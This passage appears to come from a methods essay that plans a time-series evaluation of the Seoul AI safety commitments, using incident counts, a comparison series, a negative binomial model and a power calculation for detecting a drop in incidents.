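The companies had until February 2025 to publish their frameworks, so a gradual effect makes more sense than a step. Pₜ would be 0 up to May 2024, then rise by 1/9 each month from June to reach 1 in February 2025. The series could start in January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release made incidents with such models common enough to count, and end in May 2026. That gives 17 months before the phase-in, eight during it and 16 at full strength. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, so a second analysis should leave them out. The EU AI Act is harder to account for because it entered into force in August 2024 and its first prohibitions applied on 2 February 2025, days before the companies' deadline, so no choice of date can separate its effect from that of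 the frameworks.

For a comparison, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, had something close to ideal. Change.org gave its AI writing tool to users in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before users in Australia, so Australian petitions showed what would have happened without it. They could also check that the countries had followed similar trends for 65 weeks beforehand. Seoul offers nothing like that, because the signatories released the same models everywhere. The best available comparison may be incidents that involve the same companies' models but fall outside the frameworks, such as invented citations in court filings. The model is then

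log E(Yₜ) = log(Nₜ) + β₀ + β₁·t + β₂·Pₜ + β₃·Z + β₄·Z·t + β₅·Z·Pₜ

where Z is 1 for the covered incidents and 0 for the others, and β₅ is the effect of the commitments on the log scale. Since both series come from the same products, the exposure Nₜ is the same for both and does not affect β₅. This is a real advantage when only the companies know how much people use their models. It fails if the uses behind the two kinds of incident grow at changing relative rates, for example if lawyers adopt chatbots in a rush halfway through.

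Because the monthly counts will be small, a reasonable choice is a negative binomial model that includes the previous month's count, with p-values from a parametric bootstrap. The model needs an indicator for months with a documented batch of entries. The analyst should also fit straight-line trends and run the model at placebo dates, though the 17 earlier months allow only a few such dates.

The remaining question is how large an effect this could detect. With independent months and a straight trend, the standard error of the fully phased-in effect is 0.87 times the standard deviation of a single month, so the smallest effect with 80 percent power is about 2.5 of those standard deviations. For Poisson counts, as a share of the expected count, that comes to:

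| Expected incidents a month | One series | With an equally noisy comparison | With the comparison and autocorrelation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 63 percent | 88 percent | Over 100 percent |
| 50 | 35 percent | 50 percent | 73 percent |
| 100 | 25 percent | 35 percent | 52 percent |

In mid-2026, the AI Incident Database was adding about 49 incidents a month across all developers and types of incident. Severe harms involving signatories' models are a small fraction of that. If they average fewer than about six a month, even an analysis of the single series could not reliably detect a drop to zero.

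Official reports may eventually provide a better outcome measure. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must report serious incidents to the authorities and send a final report within 60 days of resolving them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The code came too late to help evaluate the Seoul commitments, but its reports could show the trend before a later commitment if the authorities publish monthly totals and keep the definition of a serious incident fixed.
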